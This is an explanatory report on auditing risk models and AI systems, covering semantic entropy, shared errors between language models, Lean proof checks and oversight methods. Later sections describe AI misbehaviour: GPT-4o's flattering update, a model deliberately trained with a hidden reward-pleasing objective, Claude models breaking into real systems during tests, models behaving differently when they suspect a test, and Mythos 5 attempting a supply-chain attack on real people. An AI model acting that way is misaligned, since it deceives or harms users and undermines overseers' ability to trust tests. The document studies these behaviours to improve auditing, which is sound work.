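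Validators had to assess the model's design, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with outcomes, including through backtests. They also had to study overrides, the cases where staff rejected the model's output. If overrides consistently improved the results, the model probably needed revision. Another check was to compare the model with an alternative, but the regulators warned validators not to be too reassured if the two agreed.

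People who use a model every day are poor substitutes for independent validators. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) notes that they are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. A lender earning fees on subprime mortgages, for example, had little reason to complain that its model predicted too few defaults.

Annual comparisons with outcomes could have caught the growing errors in those mortgage models, but they could not have caught a biased proxy. The best protection against one was an instruction to identify, justify and document any proxies in the data. A validator who took that instruction seriously could have asked why a model used spending to represent illness.

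There is little evidence on whether independent challenge makes models more accurate. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) found that the Federal Reserve had not fully followed its own guidance, SR 11-7, when validating its stress-test models. The programme depended on a few specialists for some models, reviewers had been unable to validate changes made late in the process, and validation reports did not clearly state what had limited the reviewers' work. But the inspectors did not measure whether validation had reduced the models' errors. A bank could test this more directly by planting known faults in copies of its models and counting how many the validators find.

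The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but drops the annual review, so each bank decides how often to validate a model. It also drops the instruction on proxies, although validators should still assess how developers chose their data. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

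The change may let banks focus on their most important models instead of repeating routine reviews. It also makes it harder for validators to insist on a review that managers would prefer not to pay for, because they can no longer cite a yearly requirement. The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use these systems.

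## Consistent errors in language models

Users can check the answers of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking the same question several times. The older systems did not allow this check. A model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, usually choosing each at random, weighted by probability, so the answers can differ. If they do, the user has good reason to doubt them. But asking again does not reveal a consistent error, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

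### Measuring disagreement between answers

"Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, so a useful measure of disagreement has to compare meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a method that does this. The model answers the question about ten times. Another language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, the method calculates the entropy of the groups:

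SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. A fuller version also uses the probability that the model gave each answer, but the two versions performed about equally well.

| Fifteen answers to one question | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All 15 mean the same | 0 |
| 14 mean the same and one differs | 0.24 |
| Three groups of five | 1.10 |

The correct answer does not appear in the formula, so fifteen identical wrong answers score 0, just like fifteen identical right ones.

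Semantic entropy still detects many errors. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, it separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that treated every wording as a different answer.

Farquhar's team claims to detect only "confabulations", answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant and sometimes a similar one. The paper excludes answers that are consistently wrong because the training data contained a common misconception, because the model's reasoning fails systematically, or because training rewarded a falsehood. The researchers think these errors have different causes and need different methods. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, a wrong answer that persists however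 the question is worded.

The exclusion matters in practice. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions, and found an AUROC of only 0.58. Wrong answers varied slightly more than right ones, with an average entropy of 0.115 against 0.060, but both averages were close to zero.

### How common consistent errors are

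Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) defined consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They had a model answer each question once by choosing the most probable token at every step, then 15 more times with random sampling. They counted an error as consistent if the first answer was wrong and the other 15 all meant the same thing as the first.

The researchers then tested several detection methods on two sets of answers. The wrong answers in one set were all consistent errors, and those in the other were all inconsistent. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on SciQ, a set of science questions. The last row uses a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise wrong answers from the model's internal states. These states are the numbers the network computes as it processes an answer.

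| Detection method | AUROC, consistent errors | AUROC, inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average probability of the answer's pieces | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The figure of 0.46 follows largely from the definition. When all the answers to a question agree, the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. Some correct answers will score higher because their samples vary, so the method rates the errors as slightly safer than the correct answers. The other rows are more informative because those methods do not depend on agreement between samples. They also did worse on consistent errors, which means these errors also resemble correct answers in the model's probabilities and internal states.

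Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models from two families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. This might be partly because larger models give less varied answers, which would turn some inconsistent errors into consistent ones.

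The count also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable pieces. Tan's team used 0.5, while Farquhar's used 1, which produces more varied answers, so fewer errors would meet the definition. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a Llama model gave identical answers in ten runs for about 12% of its errors on one dataset. The paper proposes training models to give more varied answers when they are uncertain. This could expose errors that are only somewhat more probable than other answers, but probably not a misconception to which the model assigns a very high probability.

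Some newer results look much worse. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on seven datasets, usually with ten answers per question. Depending on the dataset, all the answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that the models got wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 with GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study.

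The 99% probably overstates the problem. It comes from a set of financial texts with easily confused names, and the study grouped answers using an automatic similarity score, which may have treated two different names as the same answer. On that dataset, a measure that used degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups reached an AUROC of 0.75 with GPT-5.4, compared with 0.49 for standard semantic entropy. Some of the answers that the standard method grouped together must therefore have differed in ways that helped detect errors.

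### Agreement as a guide to correctness

Many AI systems accept the most common answer and treat the size of the majority as a measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this practice on 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course. The participants sampled 50 answers each time they tested a question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition.

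In every comparison, majority answers were more often correct when agreement was higher, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the tests, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of the tests, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. Choosing the model with the more consistent answers would have meant choosing the worse one on these questions.

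Many of these errors were consistent, not the result of chance in sampling. For 28% of the science questions, every participant who tested GPT-4.1 on the question found high agreement on a wrong answer, even though they had written their own prompts. Some of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make the model seem less accurate than it is. The participants also did not record which version of each model they used. When Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than the smaller model but was no more accurate.

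Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled them on 48 questions, and the majority answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions with GPT-4.1 and 35% with GPT-4.1 mini. Shuffling the options or rewording the question is therefore an easy extra test that can expose errors repeated sampling misses, though not a misconception that persists in every version.

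Agreement among answers can also save money. In a simulation, stopping as soon as the answers reached a consensus required 60% fewer samples and did not increase errors.

### What reasoning does to errors

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They also differ from older models in size and training data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using two Qwen3 models, which let users switch reasoning on or off without changing the model itself. Each model answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general knowledge problems eight times in each mode.

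The study measured the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n answers are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, this chance is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose six of the eight answers are wrong, with one wrong answer appearing four times and another twice. Then C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47.

Turning reasoning on raised C in all ten comparisons, which covered both models on five sets of problems. C rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, and from 0.61 to 0.74 for the larger model on GPQA Diamond. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten increases by luck would be about one in 1,000, but they involve only two models, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. Reasoning also leaves fewer and perhaps harder problems unsolved, which could have explained the increase. Althoubi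 therefore repeated the analysis on problems that each model had got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, and C still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

Reasoning also made errors much rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, this share fell from 47% to 34%, while C rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Matching wrong answers therefore probably became somewhat less common overall. But when the model was wrong, its answers were more likely to agree, so a user had less warning from disagreement between them.

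Althoubi tested 280 combinations of models, datasets and methods for giving more weight to answers that seemed more confident, and none was significantly better than a simple majority vote. In the smaller Qwen3 model, final answers with a higher probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on. This may be because the chain of reasoning has already settled on an answer by then, so the probability mainly reflects how firmly it did so.

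### Whether a second model can reveal the error

Another model may get the answer right, or at least make a different mistake. Tan and colleagues gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, then trained another probe on the second model's internal states. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC for consistent errors in the Llama test from 0.79 to 0.87. In a separate test on answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a larger second model helped most, but even a 3-billion-parameter model from another family raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845. The probes are trained on answers already marked right or wrong, so they will reproduce any systematic error in the marking.

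A simpler method needs no marked answers. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a second model to calculate how improbable each piece of the first model's answer was. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, this detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. For one pair of similar-sized models, the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.90. On some trivia tests, however, the first model's own probabilities detected errors better. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the study did not separate consistent errors from others.

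Both methods work best when the two models make different mistakes, but the evidence on how often they do seems contradictory. Tan's team found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on MMLU and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, with more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

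Much of the contradiction comes from what each study counts. The invented figures below show how the same two models could produce both results.

| Model B's result on 100 consistent errors by model A | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 70 |
| A different wrong answer | 12 |
| A's wrong answer, but not in every sample | 8 |
| A's wrong answer in every sample | 10 |

By Tan's measure the overlap is 10%, because B consistently repeats A's error on 10 of the 100 questions. Kim's measure counts only the 30 questions that B gets wrong. B gives A's wrong answer on 18 of them, an overlap of 60%. The question format also matters, because Tan's free-text questions allow many different mistakes, while a multiple-choice question allows only a few.

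The most useful figure in this example for catching A's errors is 18%, the share that B repeats. Comparing the two models' answers would expose the other 82 errors. It would also flag some of A's correct answers, where B is wrong, so the user would still need a way to choose between the two answers.

The less reassuring finding is that more accurate models tend to share more errors. Kim and colleagues found this even among models from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two accurate models will agree often simply by both being right. The measure is

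κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would show. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 81.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 87%, κ is (0.87 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.30.

The calculation of κ assumes that unrelated models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A badly written question with one very plausible wrong option therefore raises κ, even if the models learned nothing in common. κ shows that models make similar mistakes but does not identify the cause.

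Shared errors also limit how accurate a group of models can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The study attributes this gap to shared errors, but giving weaker models equal votes could explain some of it. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the correct answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

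Similar problems arise when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge tends to overrate less accurate models, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. A judge from a different company may therefore not be an independent check on accuracy.

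### Inconsistent failures on long tasks

The strongest evidence that consistent errors may not dominate comes from longer tasks. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt the same task many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic error in a model's average result, and variance is the random scatter between its attempts. The study defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, so a model that makes only consistent errors has an incoherence of zero.

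Suppose a model has to write a program that passes one test, and it succeeds on 40% of attempts. Its average result is 0.4 and the target is 1, so bias² is 0.6², or 0.36. The variance is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The total error is 0.60, and incoherence is 0.24 / 0.60, or 40%. If every attempt fails, the whole error counts as bias, even if each fails for a different reason.

The researchers tested models on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning is partly a sign of a harder question, but when the researchers split the attempts at each question by length, the longer half was still more incoherent, although its accuracy was similar. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues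 conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

This result need not conflict with Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, because the two studies measured different things. If a model gives the right answer in half its attempts and the same wrong answer in the other half, its variance is high even though its wrong answers always match. Althoubi also switched reasoning on and off, while Hägele's team mostly compared long and short chains of reasoning that arose naturally. When the team allowed the models more reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for all but one of them, which is closer to Althoubi's result. Tan's stable count of consistent errors also fits Hägele's findings, because the questions were short and factual, more like the easy questions on which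 larger models became less incoherent.

Bias can matter even when variance makes up most of a model's error, because averaging repeated attempts reduces variance but not bias. Suppose a model's error is 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance and 0.02 is squared bias. Averaging 16 independent attempts cuts the variance to 0.005, so the total error falls to 0.025, and 80% of that is squared bias. Hägele's team confirmed this pattern with o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. But an AI agent that has deleted a file or sent a payment cannot always try again, so variance may matter more when models act in the world.

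The researchers also needed tasks with clear correct answers, because bias can only be defined relative to a correct answer. They believe the models' training objectives matched what these tasks required. Where a training objective is wrong, they expect bias to dominate as models become more capable.

### How current the evidence is

| Study | Main models tested |
|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral 7B, GPT-4 |
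| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Mistral 12B |
| Althoubi | Qwen3, Olmo 3, Gemma 3 |
| Hägele and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3 |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 family, with a small check on Claude models up to Opus 4.7 |
| Pawar and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 |

Most of these models came out between 2023 and 2025, one to three years before the leading models of December 2026. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are from 2026, but their developers have since released new major versions. Current models answer many of these benchmark questions correctly, so the error rates in the older studies are out of date.

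It is less clear whether the errors that remain are consistent. The trends with model size and accuracy suggest that a growing share may be, at least on short questions, but those trends come from much weaker models. Ding's check on Claude is one of the few results for a fairly recent model. Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of the science questions, and that answer was wrong on 36% of those questions. The check covered only 48 questions with ten answers each, and Ding could not control the sampling settings. Repeating Tan's count on a current model would be a better test. It would require sampling 16 answers per question, on questions hard enough that the model still gets some wrong, with reference answers that experts have checked independently.

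## Which of these audits can be used on advanced AI

Benchmark questions come with reference answers, so researchers can count a language model's errors even when the model repeats them confidently. There are no reference answers for much of the work people now give advanced AI, such as personal advice, new mathematics and computer tasks that take an AI agent many hours. Auditors can still use most of the methods that exposed faults in risk scores and benefit systems. Some are more effective than before, because a developer can rerun a model at will or inspect its internal states. The main new obstacle is that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour.

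### User ratings and the flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

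OpenAI had trained the model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A reward of this kind is a proxy, just as medical spending was in the care-management score. The target is how well a response serves the user, which nobody measures directly. In notation close to the earlier one,

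R = U + b

where R is the reward for a response, U is its real value to the user, and b is the bias in the reward.

Reinforcement learning can make such a bias worse than it was in the ratings. A model that predicts a biased label reproduces the bias, but reinforcement learning favours the responses with the highest rewards, which tend to be those with the largest b. Suppose b averages zero across ordinary responses, is unrelated to U, and both follow a bell curve. Among responses whose reward is r points above average, the expected bias is

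r × σ_b² / (σ_U² + σ_b²)

where σ_b and σ_U are the standard deviations of b and U. If b varies half as much as U, a fifth of the extra reward is bias. An auditor who checked ordinary responses before training would find no bias on average, because the errors cancel until training starts to favour one side of them.

OpenAI said that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but it believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example, the primary signal gives a frank answer 7 points and a flattering one 5, while user feedback gives them 6 and 9. If feedback has 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 6.8 to 5.8. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.0 to 6.5.

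OpenAI's checks before release did not measure sycophancy. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive user feedback. It later called this the wrong decision.

An uncertainty estimate would have supported the release. If 60% of 10,000 ratings had favoured the new version, the 95% interval would have extended only one percentage point either side, but it would have described only users' approval. Several reward models trained on the same ratings would probably all have given flattery high scores.

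An independent measure would have been fairly easy to build. An auditor could ask the model to judge the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the marks. This resembles the paired measurements that exposed the oximeters' bias, and nobody needs to know the right mark. OpenAI had researched related problems, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. It has since promised to add one, and to block a release on testers' judgement even when the user data look good. Analysts at Standard & Poor's lacked that authority when they warned about the mortgage model.

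OpenAI caught the fault quickly, partly because the behaviour changed suddenly and the company had an earlier version for comparison. If ChatGPT had flattered people just as much from its first day, monitoring would have shown no change.

### Checking proofs by computer

In mathematics, audits can use a much better reference than user ratings. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. The check does not depend on how confident the model was or how persuasive its text sounds.

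On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and broke a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

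About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). This is only weak evidence that the Lean check works, because all three withdrawals came from one error. Even if Lean made no difference, that error would have fallen among the papers without code more than half the time. Better evidence is that a proof with a wrong sign will normally fail to compile in Lean.

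Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the theorem in the paper. The formal statement is like a recorded label, and the intended theorem is the target. For example, Xena, a blog about Lean, describes a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false.

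That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the missing proof would expose the error. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the formal version includes a condition that no object can satisfy, the theorem becomes trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof with no mathematical value.

A reader may also assume that the code covers more than it does. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from the paper.

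Comparing the statements can take a lot of expert time. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is correct. This is reasonable because a wrong definition would probably have made such an exact list false and therefore impossible to prove.

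The check also needs trustworthy software and enough computing power. Lean has had a bug that undermined its guarantee. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Despite these drawbacks, Lean greatly reduces what a person has to judge. An expert can focus on the statement and its definitions and leave the steps of the proof to the computer. Software tests help in the same way but less, because a program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing in cases the tests don't cover. There is no comparable check for advice about a marriage or a business plan.

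### Looking for a hidden objective inside a model

The Pittsburgh pneumonia researchers found the asthma problem because one of their models produced rules that people could read. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can read them that way. Researchers have built tools that recover part of what such a model has learned and have tested whether auditors can use them to find a known fault.

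In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately planted a fault in a language model by giving it the objective of pleasing reward models, the systems that score responses during training in place of human raters. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of those biases. The finished model also exploited biases that the documents described but the second stage had never rewarded, so it had learned a general objective as well as the specific behaviors it was trained to perform.

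Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done. The three teams that could examine the model's internal states and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

The successful teams looked for strange behaviour, searched the training data for explanations, and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal states into thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable topic or idea. An auditor who sees the model add chocolate to an unsuitable recipe can look up which features were active and which other texts activate them. Those texts may lead the auditor to the documents about reward models.

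Planting a fault tests the auditors as well as their tools, but four teams is a very small sample. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The comparison between the two levels of access depends on the one team that failed.

The planted fault may also have been easier to find than a natural one. The training data contained documents that practically described it, while a fault that arises by accident, such as GPT-4o's flattery, may have no written description anywhere. It is still plausible that auditors do better with inside access. Obermeyer's team also needed to know the training label to explain the care-management score's bias. Outside auditors of commercial AI can usually only ask the model questions, as the unsuccessful team did.

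### What random audits cost

Random audits work on AI systems as they do on tax returns, provided someone can judge each case. The earlier bound, which rules out an error rate above about 1% after 300 clean checks, assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they miss a share m of the errors, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − p(1 − m))ⁿ, where p is the true error rate, and the upper bound becomes

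p ≈ 3 / [n(1 − m)]

Reviewers who miss half the errors can rule out only error rates above 2%. If the model's outputs reflect a misconception that the reviewers also hold, they will miss every error of that kind, however many outputs they check.

Expert time is the other difficulty. If a specialist needs two weeks to check one research manuscript (an invented figure), checking 300 would take one specialist more than 11 years. A company could use another AI system to screen the manuscripts first, but that system may make the same mistakes as the one being audited, as the comparisons between language models showed.

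Very rare failures are almost impossible to find by random sampling. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

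The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If each incident occupied one transcript, a person reading at random would need to read about 120 million transcripts to expect to find one, so a targeted search is the only practical method here.

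The four known incidents also provide a small test of the search. Finding all four shows, with 95% confidence, only that the search detects at least about 47% of such incidents, since 0.47⁴ is roughly 0.05, and even that assumes the four are typical. They all occurred in tests built by one outside partner, so finding them provides little evidence about other kinds of failure. Anthropic could learn more by hiding a few dozen varied, artificial incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

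### Field trials and incident reports

MetroHealth ran a field trial of its sepsis alarm, and developers of AI systems can run much larger ones. OpenAI ran such a trial when it tested the GPT-4o update on a small group of users, but it measured ratings, preferences and usage instead of what happened to people who followed the advice. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Developers could follow volunteers for several months and ask how their decisions had turned out. However, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so the results of such a slow trial might describe a version that people no longer used.

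Failures that a trial misses may appear in incident reports. California and the European Union require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027.

| Law | When the duty applies | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
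| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025, with EU enforcement powers since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Without undue delay |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the 15-day and 72-hour limits. Fines in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation. In the EU they can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026). The EU's voluntary code of practice sets more specific deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

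These duties target severe events. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from the theft of a model, harm from catastrophic risks, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The EU's broader definition includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, as well as violations of fundamental rights. The GPT-4o update affected a great many people but would probably not have qualified under California's definition.

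A reporting deadline also cannot make a developer discover an incident sooner. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. Like appeals against benefit decisions, incident reports cover only the failures that someone noticed, so regulators cannot use them to estimate how common a failure is. They can still show how a failure happened, much as one well-reasoned ruling exposed the fault in Robodebt's averaging. They are most useful when they include enough detail for other researchers to repeat the conditions.

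### Models that recognise tests

COMPAS gave a defendant the same score whether a court or a researcher supplied the answers, but an advanced language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Detecting a test may not change the model's behaviour, so auditors need to know how often it does.

Anthropic looked for signs that awareness of being tested had changed the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newest models. It used tools that read the model's internal states, and a second model then scored the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The article argues that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the behaviour look better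 or worse, or by how much.

Without such an estimate, a test leaves a wide range of possible misbehaviour rates. Suppose awareness did not affect 57% of the transcripts, and the model misbehaves in 1% of those. If we don't know how it would have behaved without awareness in the other 43%, its true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 43.6%. More tests of the same kind would make the 1% more precise but would hardly narrow the range. The missing outcomes of detained defendants pose a similar problem.

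A model's frequent suspicion that it is being tested would matter less if it were equally frequent in ordinary use, because the model could then behave the same way in both settings. Auditors therefore need to compare tests with real use, for example by measuring suspicion in transcripts of real work or by building tests from copies of real tasks. They could also weaken the model's internal signs of test awareness and see whether its behaviour changes, although this might affect other behaviour too.

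Test awareness can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on. The targets were real people with no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

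This finding is a reason to count bad behaviour in a test even when the model concluded that nothing was real, because that conclusion can be wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model suspects a test. The experiments also show that a model's explanation is not an independent measure of why it acted, since the same system produced both.

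The problem may be growing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that help people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### One model for many tasks

The care-management score had one purpose, so an auditor could compare it with one kind of evidence. A general model may give medical advice, grade essays and write software, and an auditor needs separate evidence for each task. Checking 1,000 tasks 60 times each would take 60,000 checks, and a new version of the model may require as many again.

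A fault in a widely used model also reaches many people at once. OpenAI said in April 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. When hospitals use hundreds of separate scores, one hospital's mistake may be visible because its results differ from the others', but that comparison is missing when everyone uses the same model. But the developer can correct the fault everywhere in about a day, as OpenAI did, whereas hospitals were still using Epic's first sepsis model years after its replacement came out.

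Errors can also spread into the evidence that auditors use. Suppose a company uses model A to label customer complaints, then trains model B on those labels to check A's work. If A consistently mislabels one kind of complaint, B learns the same mistake and the two agree. In the earlier notation, B converges to the target plus A's bias, b(X), so comparing A with B does not reveal that bias. Buying B from another company does not help if its training data also came from A.

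Some of the checks described above have a similar weakness. Claude reviewed transcripts of Claude's own behaviour, and AI wrote the definitions behind Axiom's theorem. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, but a person or another independent method should check a sample, particularly of cases the AI reviewer judged harmless. Keeping some data that people collected without AI would also help, just as blood samples helped researchers check oximeters.

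### How far the older cases apply

One view is that advanced AI has the same kind of problem as the older systems and needs the same remedies. The GPT-4o update supports this view, because OpenAI replaced the target with a convenient proxy and tested the result against similar proxies, and its managers overruled people who had noticed something wrong. Auditors of AI also have advantages that earlier auditors lacked. For example, a developer can give a model the same task a thousand times and change one detail, whereas nobody could treat the same pneumonia patient once in hospital and once at home.

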